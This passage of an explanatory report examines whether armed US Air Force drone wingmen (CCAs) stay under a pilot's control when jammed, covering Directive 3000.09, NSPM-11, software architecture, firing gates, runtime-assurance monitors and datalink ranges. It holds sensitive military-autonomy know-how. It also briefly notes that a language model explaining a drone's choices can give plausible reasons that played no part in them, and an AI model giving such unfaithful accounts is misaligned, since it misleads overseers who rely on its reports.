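Other provisions depend on someone being able to communicate with the weapon. Designers must give operators feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Under the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive adopts, people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. If a CCA lost its link, any such cut-off would have to work on board, without input from the pilot.

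### Approval by senior officials

Autonomous weapons outside the exemptions need approval twice (paragraph 1.2.c). Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, they check that the weapon accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that tests included realistic enemy action, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

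The requirement extends to weapons "with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation". A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from review only if none of its modes is intended to operate autonomously. If the Air Force gave the CCA a wartime mode in which a jammed drone attacks targets that nobody selected, it would need both approvals even if it kept that mode switched off in peacetime.

An approved autonomous weapon must go through review again if a large change to its algorithms, missions, targets or likely countermeasures takes it outside what officials approved. The Air Force buys the CCA's software separately from the aircraft, so new software alone could trigger a review. Every later change must also be tested. In 2022 Major General Heather Pringle, then head of the Air Force Research Laboratory, described a much faster ideal to The War Zone and other outlets: "code in the morning,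 fly in the afternoon". The directive requires that engineers be able to reprogram the software quickly, but also that they show the changes have not weakened critical safety features. These requirements will conflict during a war, because safety checks take time.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the CCA has been through senior review. If the aircraft needs approval, the first was probably due already, since formal development in smaller programmes begins soon after an early design review. The second is due before operational use, which no CCA has reached. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. If the Air Force considers the CCA purely semi-autonomous, Pentagon rules should require it to record that judgement before development and again before fielding.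 That record would show which reading of the July release is correct.

The deputy secretary of defence may waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials requests it. The 2012 version of the directive did not allow the waiver to cover the legal review. The 2023 version drops that exception, although a separate paragraph still requires the services to review the legality of every such weapon.

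### The exemptions for defence

Some autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review because they are used only for defense. They must be operator-supervised, which means they are designed so that an operator can step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. They may attack only "materiel" targets. An incoming missile plainly counts as materiel. An enemy fighter arguably does too, since the target is the aircraft, even though there is a person inside.

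A weapon may defend a crewed platform, such as an F-22, against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The 2012 text covered only weapons on board the platform. The 2023 text adds "networked defense", so a CCA flying beside an F-22 can now qualify.

The other relevant exemption, also new in 2023, covers the defence of deployed drones. It is looser than the exemption for crewed aircraft because it is not limited to "local defense" or to "time-critical or saturation attacks". A supervised CCA that fires at fighters approaching another CCA forty miles away is arguably defending it. If the Air Force read the exemption that broadly, much of any air battle fought by CCAs ahead of the crewed jets could count as defence. The Pentagon may not intend this, but the text does not rule it out.

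Both exemptions depend on supervision, which jamming interrupts. They cover weapons that the Pentagon intends to use under an operator's supervision, and a commander who sends CCAs where he expects to lose contact seems to intend to use them without it. A lawyer for the Air Force could argue that the definition concerns design, so a CCA built with a veto for its pilot remains operator-supervised even while a jammer blocks the veto, but this argument seems weaker. Commanders of American forces in each region must also ensure that nobody uses a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval.

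### The clause about lost communications

For ten years, the Pentagon had a rule for almost exactly this situation. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on drones to ensure that, in the event of "degraded or lost communications", the weapon would not select and engage targets that "an authorized human operator" had not already selected. A drone could finish an attack on the pilot's chosen target after the link failed, but it could not look for a new one. However, senior officials could approve weapons that fell outside the rule.

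The clause is not in the 2023 text, and the policy paragraphs, the sections on testing and review, and the glossary contain no equivalent. The text mentions jamming and degraded communications only in its definition of "failure", which lists them as possible causes alongside coding errors and decoys.

The 2023 text preserves part of the 2012 clause's effect. A jammed CCA that picks new targets meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, so the Air Force may not field it in that role without senior approval or a waiver. But the 2012 clause limited what engineers could design the aircraft to do after losing contact, while the 2023 text depends on whether officials intend it to have an autonomous mode. A CCA could have software capable of choosing new targets after losing its link, along with an instruction to crews never to use it that way. The 2012 clause would have prohibited that design,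 but under the 2023 text the Air Force could argue that no such mode is "intended".

The Pentagon also added a sentence to the definition of failure. Under it, reducing the risk of failures means bringing unintended attacks down to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission. Forces need not minimise the risk by "never engaging targets". A programme office could cite that sentence against a demand that jammed drones always hold their fire.

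The revision removed the one explicit rule for armed drones under jamming, although accounts from the time fairly described it as mild overall. In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an article on a Pentagon website, Garamone (2023) stressed that commanders and operators must still act with appropriate care and within the law of war. Experts told Breaking Defense that the new version mainly added clarifications, a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, without major new limits.

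### The rewrite that Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and orders a review every year after that. The new version must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It must also be consistent with the memorandum's general policy, which includes faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

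Two of the policy's requirements conflict when a CCA is jammed. The government is to use only controllable AI, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can do that for a drone that has lost its link. The government must also ensure that no company or adversary can block or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend, but an adversary can do this by jamming a CCA that needs a message before each shot. The second requirement is probably aimed at software suppliers, since it lists contract clauses as the means, but its wording also covers adversaries. The memorandum does not mention human judgement over the use of force, the directive's central phrase since 2012.

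Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later. Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, that an adversary might manipulate a badly tested weapon to cause such an incident, and that an ally might respond by withdrawing permission to use its bases or airspace. Losing that permission would matter in a war over Taiwan, since the nearest airfields are in Japan and the Philippines. Gallego asked six questions, including whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on or passing through their territory, and requested answers by 26 June. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the memorandum also reversed several oversight requirements from the Biden administration.

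Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less alarmed. He told NOTUS that he and his colleagues had written it to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Others want the update to go further. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should treat software that selects targets and directs force as a weapon system itself. For the CCA, the Pentagon would have to review both the drone that fires and the program that divides targets among several drones.

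The Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The January 2023 text is therefore the latest public version, and a new version's requirements for a CCA under jamming are unknown. Some of them may stay secret, since Trump also ordered a classified annex to his memorandum.

The Pentagon is reorganizing the forces that will use such weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new headquarters for drone warfare is to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The memo, dated 30 November, does not address Directive 3000.09. Its two signatories wrote that if Congress does not pass legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

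### What Congress requires and what it might add

The laws that the Congressional Research Service lists on this subject require the Pentagon to inform Congress. The secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. Every year until the end of 2029, he must also report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A fiscal 2026 law added a requirement to notify Congress of any waiver. None of these provisions forbids a CCA from firing without contact. The law of war still applies to such a shot, but it does not require a pilot to be on the radio.

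Congress may go further in the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. The draft would write the review process into law and require personnel to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement. Weapons would have to let human operators supervise them and intervene or end an attack, and would need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of how the weapons select targets and set up a database of failures and near misses.

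Those requirements would be hard to apply to a jammed CCA because nobody is on board to take manual control. If Congress meant that supervision must be possible at the moment of firing, the draft would bar any shot after the link is lost, even at a target the pilot had already selected. If Congress meant only that designers must provide for supervision, a CCA with a good radio and a veto button would comply even when jammed. Liang's account mentions no provision on lost communications, so the Pentagon would probably have to interpret the law.

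The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, would only require the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind. Liang wrote in the summer that final passage of the Senate text was uncertain. The Senate committee took most of its wording from a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, one of several that Democratic senators had introduced. Its draft would also require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that these weapons work against adaptive enemies. The Pentagon had asked that year to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

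Horowitz told NOTUS that one way Congress could make a difference was to pass a law on "the centrality of the human" in decisions about force. In his view, this is true even if the Pentagon handles the rewrite well.

### Who can change each limit

The statements, the directive, the laws and the drone's software each restrain a CCA differently, and people can undo some of these restraints much faster than others.

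| Limit | Who can change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Promise, such as the July release | Air Force leaders | At once, with a new statement |
| Policy, such as Directive 3000.09 | The secretary or deputy secretary of defence, or the president by ordering it | Months for a rewrite; for a waiver, as long as one signature takes |
| Law | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Often a year or more |
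| Software limit | The Air Force and its software supplier | Minutes for a setting; months or years for an ability that engineers have yet to build |

Of these constraints, a promise is the easiest to change. The Air Force changed its wording from "throughout development and testing" to "at all times" within five months. That made the promise stronger, but a later change could weaken it just as quickly. Breaking the promise would do political damage, though the damage would be smallest in a war that was going badly.

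The directive is internal policy that the armed forces must follow. The 2012 version lasted ten years, while Trump allowed 90 days for the next rewrite. Commanders can change rules of engagement faster, even during a campaign, but those rules may not permit what the directive forbids. A commander who wanted jammed CCAs to attack any J-20 in an area would need senior approval for that use, or a waiver. The 30-day notice of a change to the directive informs Congress, possibly after the fighting has started, but does not let it block the change.

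Law is the most durable restraint on paper because it is slow to change, but it can be vague. If Congress repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining it, the Pentagon will keep most of its current freedom to decide what is appropriate.

A software limit acts on the aircraft itself. The other three limits restrain people, who can no longer control the drone once its link is gone. If the code lets a CCA fire only at targets the pilot selected, a jammed CCA will hold its fire against everything else, whatever headquarters has since decided. How firm the limit is depends on how the engineers build it. If it is a setting that planners choose before take-off, they can change it between the morning's flight and the afternoon's. If the CCA has no software that can identify a J-20 by itself, the Air Force would have to develop and test some before lifting the limit.

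A supplier would struggle to keep a limit that the government opposed. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, and Liang reports that the Pentagon then took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic for refusing to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. The June memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system its forces depend on, or materially modify one without government approval. The Air Force will therefore decide, with its chosen software supplier, how strictly a CCA is held to the July promise when nobody can communicate with it.

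## What the software decides and what it leaves to the pilot

A CCA runs two sets of software, often written by two different companies. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft in the air. Mission autonomy chooses its tactics, so a request to fire would normally start there. The Air Force separated the two so that it could change a drone's tactics without proving again that the drone flies safely.

In the U.S. Air Force's briefing slides *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft's maker supplies flight autonomy and a separate provider supplies mission autonomy. According to Anduril, as reported in Prus's *U.S. Air Force selects Anduril Lattice mission autonomy software*, flight autonomy covers take-off, level flight, navigation between waypoints and landing, while mission autonomy lets several drones work together on a complex task. For example, if the mission software calls for a turn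 to the west and a descent to 25,000 feet, the flight software moves the control surfaces and adjusts the engine.

A YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026 because of a fault in the flight layer. The autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The company's president told Aviation Week that the autopilot was a new, high-performance design made for the prototype (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). General Atomics changed the software after a safety review with the Air Force.

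The crash matters for armed drones because a CCA's weight and balance change whenever it releases a missile, and an AIM-120 weighs about 350 pounds. Rules about firing are useful only if the autopilot can keep the aircraft flying. The crash is not evidence about the quality of anyone's mission software.

### Software that can change in mid-flight

The three companies with money to finish a product quickly are Shield AI, which makes Hivemind; Collins Aerospace, which makes Sidekick; and Anduril, which makes Lattice for Mission Autonomy. Hivemind had already flown on a General Atomics MQ-20 drone, a Navy target drone and an Airbus helicopter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*. Anduril came to the contract late. It was already rebuilding its software at its own expense when it learned in mid-2025 that the Air Force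 had not chosen it for the next stage of prototyping. It then sped up its investment and first flew the new version on a YFQ-44A on 24 February 2026.

All three work with the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, or A-GRA, a government-owned standard for connecting mission software to aircraft. Software that follows the standard should run on any aircraft built to it. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* describes a shared development kit that came with the standard. The Air Force has since published the standard. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the government's overview, claims that crews can move software between aircraft types in hours instead of months.

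Anduril tested the idea on its own aircraft in February 2026, according to its chief engineer for the Fury, who described the flight at a San Diego conference covered by Aerospace America (2026). Flight autonomy took the YFQ-44A to the test area, where Hivemind took over and worked through a set of test cards, which are lists of manoeuvres and tasks. Control then switched in the air to Anduril's own mission software, which ran the same cards. Both programs operated the aircraft successfully. Two months later, Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft switched between three companies' programs on a three-hour flight, according to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026), a legal analysis published at West Point.

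These flights show that the connections work. They are weaker evidence about tactics, because the published descriptions do not compare how well the programs performed. Two programs could also respond differently to the same order, so a pilot who has learned how Hivemind patrols may be surprised by Lattice. An authorization she gave while one program was running would have to either transfer to the other or lapse, and neither the flights nor the overview of the standard establishes which would happen.

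The contracts encourage frequent software changes. Under the June 2026 awards, the Air Force may license software from any of its six suppliers at any time over six years. It pays the full fee only if the product meets operators' needs, which it will judge partly by their feedback and by performance in combat. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* adds that crews can update mission software quickly without affecting airworthiness, the aircraft's fitness to fly. However, a new version that doesn't affect airworthiness could still identify targets less reliably than the old one.

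### From an order to a proposed shot

Pilots give a CCA intent-based orders, which state a result and leave the method to the software. At the San Diego conference, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger of Air Combat Command said this lets one operator manage several aircraft while concentrating on larger tactical choices. Tests with an F-22 and an MQ-20 drone suggest what these orders might include. The F-22 pilot could tell the drone to perform a tactical manoeuvre, change its waypoints, fly a combat air patrol or engage an airborne threat, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20*.

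The Air Force has not published the CCA's actual engagement sequence, so this example is only an illustration. An F-22 pilot east of Taiwan marks an area on a cockpit tablet and selects "patrol". The message goes to the CCA by datalink. The mission software chooses an altitude, a speed and a route around the area. It also decides where to point the radar and perhaps when to switch it off, since its transmissions reveal the aircraft's position. The flight software then flies the route.

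Forty minutes later the CCA detects an aircraft approaching from the west. The software decides whether the echoes belong to a new aircraft or one already on the pilot's display, and estimates its confidence in the aircraft type. It sends her a track with a suggested identity. She checks the track against what the AWACS and her own sensors show, finds that the controller has declared it hostile, and selects "intercept".

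The software now works out a path that brings the CCA within missile range while giving the enemy a poor shot in return. If a second CCA is nearby, the software may send it to the enemy's other side. The pilot does not need to direct any of this, and she would be too busy to do so. When the missile has a good chance of reaching the target, the CCA sends a request to fire. The pilot confirms that the track is still the one she meant, then approves the request. The software picks the exact moment, releases the missile and sends it corrections.

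Borger described much the same division, in which software may help identify threats and recommend an engagement, but operators confirm that a target is hostile and authorize the release. He based this on Directive 3000.09, which he said requires humans to stay in control of lethal decisions. The directive does not go that far, so he was describing how the Air Force intends to operate, which it could change with senior approval.

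Collins's Sidekick uses a looser form of supervision for ordinary tasks. In February 2026 it flew a YFQ-42A for four hours while an operator on the ground issued high-level commands. The Lieber Institute describes the operator as on the loop while the software carries out tasks within the stated intent. This is sensible for routes and radar settings. If a supplier extended it to weapons, the pilot would have only a veto, which jamming could block.

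### Where the limit on firing might sit

Engineers could put the rule "no shot without approval" in several places, and the choice affects how easily somebody could remove it.

The mission software could enforce the rule by not sending a release command until an approval message arrived. Each supplier would then have to build the rule into its own product, and testers would need to check it again after each update. Switching programs mid-flight would also replace the code that enforces the rule.

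Engineers could instead put a separate gate at the weapon interface, the equipment that passes target data and the release signal to the missile. The gate would need its own copy of the pilot's approval and would block the release without it, whatever the mission software requested. Crewed fighters have a rough equivalent in the master arm switch, which must be on before the trigger will fire a missile. The gate would keep working if the mission software were replaced. It could also be the simplest part of the system to test, because it would only have to check for a valid approval.

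In the weakest version, only a setting or an instruction to crews would keep a CCA from firing by itself.

Public evidence does not show which version the Air Force chose. Before the July 2026 missile shot, the Air Force tested the data link between the aircraft and its weapon and checked that the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely, according to its release on the test. These checks show that a person's command can reach the missile, but not that only a person can issue a release command. A U.S. Air Force briefing slide lists the standards for connecting weapons separately from the one for autonomy, so a gate outside the mission software would fit the design, but the slide does not mention one. General Dale White's phrase "pilot-defined parameters" hints that the mission software can at least store limits and act on them.

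The Lieber Institute describes another possible safeguard, called runtime assurance. A separate monitor checks the autonomy software as it runs and keeps it within limits that have already been tested. If the software exceeds those limits, the monitor switches to a simpler mode or returns control to a human operator. Such a monitor could block an unapproved shot, but with the link jammed it could not return control to an operator and could only switch to the simpler mode.

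Open Arsenal's overview of A-GRA does not mention authority over weapons. The detailed standard might define an approval message, but that would not show what a supplier's code does when no answer arrives. Two CCAs could send the same request over the same interface, and one might treat ten seconds of silence as a refusal while the other fell back on an earlier permission. To settle this, the Air Force would have to say what the software does without an answer and whether a setting can change it.

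### Tests of software beside pilots

The public record covers software, interfaces and weapons, but none of the flights described here is known to have taken place with the control link jammed. The Air Force may have run jamming tests and kept them secret.

The best-known forerunner of the CCA's software flew the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. In 2023, in a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could switch the software off, so supervising it required no datalink. DARPA said that they never had to do so during the dogfights. The trials showed that software trained by machine learning could manoeuvre a real fighter against a skilled opponent at close range. They offer little evidence about supervising a drone fifty miles away, because the supervisors were in the aircraft.

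The Air Force's trials at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida are closer to the CCA's job. The base has two XQ-58s, uncrewed jets roughly the size of a CCA that serve as stand-ins for it. Major Trent McMullen, an F-15 pilot who leads a division of the test squadron there, told the San Diego conference that the team began with navigation and safety checks, then moved to one-on-one intercepts beyond visual range. Programs called agents flew these intercepts. Some followed scripted rules, while others used deep reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats a task many times in simulation and adjusts itself to earn a higher score.

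In the most recent of these trials, an F-15E and an F-16 flew with two autonomously controlled XQ-58s in a two-against-two scenario beyond visual range. The main aim was to find out how hard the pilot had to work, and how well the pilot understood the situation, while flying one aircraft and managing others. The team produced recommendations for the cockpit display, including how to show the drones' planned actions. McMullen said that creating the agents had been easier than connecting them to older hardware and datalinks or meeting requirements written without autonomy in mind.

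McMullen's team also required every agent, including the most advanced learned ones, to request permission before a simulated shot. This is the clearest public example of the Air Force keeping its promise in flight. However, the trial used experimental agents on substitute aircraft, with no real missile and no reported interruption of the pilot's replies. Aerospace America does not report how often pilots refused a request, how long they took to answer, or what the agent did while it waited.

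The Navy tried a similar arrangement with a simulated leader. NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation procurement command, reported that two BQM-177A target drones flew with Hivemind while a virtual F/A-18 ordered them to defend patrol areas. When two simulated enemy aircraft tried to enter, the drones responded as ordered. Mixing real and simulated aircraft lets testers repeat dangerous situations cheaply, and Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, has also recommended the method for the CCA. Because the intruders were simulated, the test could not show how real sensors would have detected and identified a real one.

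On 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 in flight, with matching software-defined radios on both aircraft, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Lockheed Martin and L3Harris Collaborate on Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Flight Test* (2025). The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) describes a later test in which an F-22 again directed an MQ-20. General Atomics said that this time the drone's software also used the drone's sensors to make "independent decisions". The company did not explain which decisions, and the phrase could cover anything from avoiding a collision to choosing whom to pursue.

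In the summer of 2026 both CCA prototypes flew beside crewed fighters, but the fighters did not control them. The TWZ article *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) described a true demonstration of teaming as still to come. That demonstration came in early October, with one pilot managing one drone, which is the easiest case. D'Urso (2026) reported in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that an F-22 pilot gave high-level tactical directions to a YFQ-44A, whose software then performed manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

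### The two missile shots

Two CCA prototypes have fired real missiles. The YFQ-44A did so in July 2026 during a test flown from Edwards Air Force Base in California. The AIM-120 was inert, an Air Force spokesperson said in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026), and the target existed only as data. Anduril called the shot an "end-to-end, beyond-line-of-sight strike", according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force reaches CCA milestone with live-firing of missile* (2026).

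The YFQ-42A followed in November over the Navy's China Lake range in California (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*). Its target was also digital (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). It fired the missile from an internal bay, which the Fury lacks. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, notes that carrying weapons inside makes the aircraft harder to see on radar, an advantage for a drone that flies ahead of the fighters.

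A digital target suits a first firing because testers can place it anywhere without risking an aircraft, and the shot still shows that the missile leaves the drone cleanly and that the aircraft can load it with target data. But the testers created the target, so nobody had to identify it. Identification would be the hard part of the pilot's decision in a war over Taiwan, and neither shot tested it.

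The person who approved the July shot was probably on the ground. No F-22 had controlled a YFQ-44A before October, and the crewed fighters that flew beside the drones that summer were not directing them. An operator on the ground could focus only on the test, with engineers close by, which is much easier than being a pilot in combat. The table lists the two firings alongside the other flights.

| Test | Who gave the orders | Shot |
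|---|---|---|
| Two XQ-58s at Eglin | A pilot flying with them | Simulated, after a request |
| Two BQM-177As for the Navy | A virtual F/A-18 | None reported |
| YFQ-42A with Sidekick, February 2026 | An operator on the ground | None reported |
| YFQ-44A, July 2026 | A human operator, probably on the ground | Real missile, digital target |
| YFQ-44A, October 2026 | An F-22 pilot | None reported; simulated combat tasks |
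| YFQ-42A, November 2026 | A human operator | Real missile, digital target |

No test in the table included a fighter pilot approving a real missile launch from a drone. Each part has worked separately, but the Air Force will need to combine them before any CCA enters service. It is also trying to clear weapons for its aircraft faster. Colonel Alec Spencer, whose office approves each pairing of aircraft and weapon, told the San Diego conference that he wanted engineers to rely more on modelling and comparison with similar cases. For an urgent need, he would accept an 80 per cent solution where the office used to seek 99.9 per cent, provided engineers clearly described the remaining risk. His approval covers whether a weapon separates safely from the aircraft. Software that identifies targets would need a separate standard, and an 80 per cent solution would be much more serious there.

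### When approval is a real judgement

A pilot who taps "approve" has formally authorized a shot, but whether she has exercised judgment depends on what she knows, how much time she has, and whether she could have had any reason to refuse.

On 1 December 2026 Cropsey told a conference on military training and simulation that pilots might not have attention to spare, because operators already face a "massive cognitive load" that overwhelms them in real time. Trevithick quoted him as saying that "we risk drowning people in the data" once the Air Force connects all its sensors. Cropsey wants to make a complicated battle simple for the user, the way a phone hides its electronics behind a touchscreen. He argued that the system is not ready if a lethal decision isn't "largely intuitive" to the person in the middle of the fight.

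The requests to fire could accumulate quickly. Suppose a pilot directs four CCAs, and each finds two enemy fighters. If the two sides fly toward each other at 500 knots each, the distance between them shrinks by almost 17 nautical miles a minute. If the requests arrive at 50 nautical miles and the pilot wants every missile launched by 35, she has 54 seconds to make eight decisions. That is less than seven seconds each, and she must also fly her F-22 during that time.

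She could save time by approving the fighters in groups. If the eight fighters are flying as two formations of four, she has 27 seconds for each formation. But she would be relying on the software to track which aircraft belong to each formation, and her approval would cover any stray aircraft it wrongly included. She could also approve everything the software recommends. Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it automation bias, and the Lieber Institute warns that it can erode an operator's independent judgement. The institute adds that an operator supervising several drones at high tempo may not exercise meaningful judgement even when the system is designed to allow it.

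Time pressure also comes from the drone's position. If a CCA keeps flying towards the enemy while it waits for the pilot's answer, its risk of being shot down grows. If it turns away to wait, the pilot may lose the shot. Either way, the pilot has an incentive to approve quickly, and what the software does while it waits affects how strong that incentive is.

Current designs rely on tablet-like touchscreens in the cockpit. A tablet can show a patrol area clearly, and choosing from a few prepared tasks is quicker than describing them by voice. But a pilot looking down at a tablet cannot watch her other displays, and pressing a small button accurately is hard during a violent turn. Showing the drones' intentions, as the Eglin team advises, would help her notice a mistake before a request arrives. If a CCA displays "moving to attack track 12", she has perhaps half a minute to object that track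 12 may be a friendly aircraft returning with a broken transponder.

What the software leaves out matters as much as what it displays. Simplifying the picture means someone must decide which contacts deserve attention, how to rank them and how to express doubt. One design might show an aircraft as a red symbol marked "hostile". Another might show that the aircraft sent no transponder reply, that its radar resembles a J-20's, and that nobody saw where it took off. Both fit on a tablet, but only the second gives the pilot evidence to question. Cropsey's intuitive interface would be quicker to use, but it could easily lead the pilot to decide by reflex.

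How well the pilot can check a target also depends on whether she has a second source. If the AWACS or her own radar is tracking the same aircraft, she can compare the CCA's identification with theirs. If the CCA is far ahead and is the only one to detect the target, all her evidence comes from the aircraft that would fire. Her approval then rests mostly on trust in the software. That trust may be justified, but only by earlier testing, because nothing on her screen can confirm it.

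Testers could measure how well pilots judge these requests by mixing a few wrongly identified aircraft into a simulated battle, varying the number of CCAs, and counting how many of the errors pilots catch. If pilots with two CCAs refused nearly all the bad requests and pilots with six approved most of them, the Air Force would know roughly how many CCAs a pilot can handle before approving requests without judging them. The published accounts of the Eglin trials describe an interest in workload and awareness but include no such result.

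### Asking a learned agent for its reasons

Fighter pilots learn to trust a wingman largely in the debrief after each flight, where they ask each other why they turned, fired or held back. A scripted program is fairly easy to review this way because an engineer can find the rule that applied. A learned agent is harder to review because its choices come from a very large set of numbers adjusted in training, and those numbers do not correspond to reasons a pilot would recognize.

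The Air Force treats the ability to find out what the autonomy did, and why, as a condition for putting CCAs into service. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit that experiments with them, spoke about this at a 2026 symposium covered by the journalist Aspen Pflughoeft. After early demonstrations, software engineers went through code and results to find out what had happened, but Jensen's team soon decided that this would not work for pilots. "We can't have the dude in the corner searching through the code," he said. He would like to ask a large language model, the kind of AI behind modern chatbots, what the autonomy did at a certain time and place and why.

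That would make debriefs much faster, but the explanation would come from a second model describing the first. A language model can produce a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. Its answers would be more useful if it had to cite recorded data for each one, such as the track the CCA was following and the options it rejected. Engineers could also test an explanation by replaying the flight in simulation with one detail changed. If the explanation is that the CCA turned because of an enemy radar, they can remove the radar and see whether the CCA still turns.

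By early 2025, Anduril had found that it needed to explain better why its software took particular actions in tests, and to make the software behave in ways that felt natural to pilots. It then hired former fighter pilots and weapons instructors, who helped build tools for planning missions, monitoring them in flight and reviewing them afterwards. This account comes from Anduril, so it is better evidence of what the company set out to fix than of whether the fix worked.

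The Lieber Institute notes that many commercial programs contain proprietary algorithms, which limit how closely government lawyers can examine them when reviewing a weapon's legality. Frequent updates make it hard to keep the records current. Jamming makes review harder because it can disrupt how software combines data from several sensors, so an agent that behaved predictably in tests without jamming may behave differently in war.

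Reviewing a flight also requires records of it. A crewed fighter usually brings its recordings home, but the Air Force is prepared to lose CCAs, and a drone's onboard recordings are lost if it is shot down. The drone could send a copy by datalink as it flies, but an enemy might detect the extra transmissions. If the link is jammed, the copy stops when the pilot loses contact. If the drone is then shot down, there may be no record of the decisions that most need explaining.

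## How the link to the pilot works and how it fails

A pilot gets information about a distant CCA through her aircraft's radio receiver, and the drone gets her orders through its own. Messages can travel directly between the two aircraft, through a third aircraft, or by satellite. The public record doesn't make clear which datalinks the production CCAs will carry, but the Air Force and its suppliers have tried all three routes with other drones.

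### Direct links and the horizon

Aircraft datalinks mostly use frequencies that travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the earth eventually blocks them. Engineers estimate the limit, called the radio horizon, with a simple formula:

d = 4.12 × (√h1 + √h2)

Here d is the distance in kilometres and h1 and h2 are the heights of the two antennas in metres. Two aircraft at 12,000 metres (about 39,000 feet) can reach each other up to about 900 kilometres, or 490 nautical miles, apart. A 10-metre mast on the ground can reach an aircraft at that height up to about 460 kilometres, or 250 nautical miles, away.

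A fighter will therefore almost always be within radio horizon of its drones, but a controller on the ground often will not. Okinawa and northern Luzon are both at least 400 nautical miles from the middle of the Taiwan Strait, so an operator there needs a relay or a satellite to reach a CCA over it. Flying low also shortens the link's range. If a CCA descends to 300 metres to hide from radar, an F-22 at 12,000 metres can still reach it from 520 kilometres away, but another CCA at 300 metres has to be within about 140 kilometres. Taiwan's central mountains, which rise to almost 4,000 metres, can block the link to a low-flying drone at much shorter distances.

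In September 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said that armed CCAs had to be under "tight control" and that this required line-of-sight communications, according to Breaking Defense (2024). An armed CCA that lost contact would return to base by default. Kendall left office in January 2025, and his successors can decide otherwise.

Link 16 is the most widely used direct link among American and allied aircraft. It broadcasts in all directions, so every aircraft on the network can share the same tracks, but an enemy in any direction can also detect the transmission. Stealth fighters have their own links, which send narrow beams towards friendly aircraft. The F-22's Intra-Flight Data Link is incompatible with the F-35's Multifunctional Advanced Data Link.

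That is a problem for CCAs, because F-22 pilots will control them first and F-35 pilots later. An F-35 pilot could not take over a drone equipped only for the F-22's link when the F-22 left. The F-22 and MQ-20 in General Atomics' October 2025 test avoided this problem by using matching radios. Software sets the form of these radios' signal, so engineers can change it without replacing the hardware.

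### Relays and satellites

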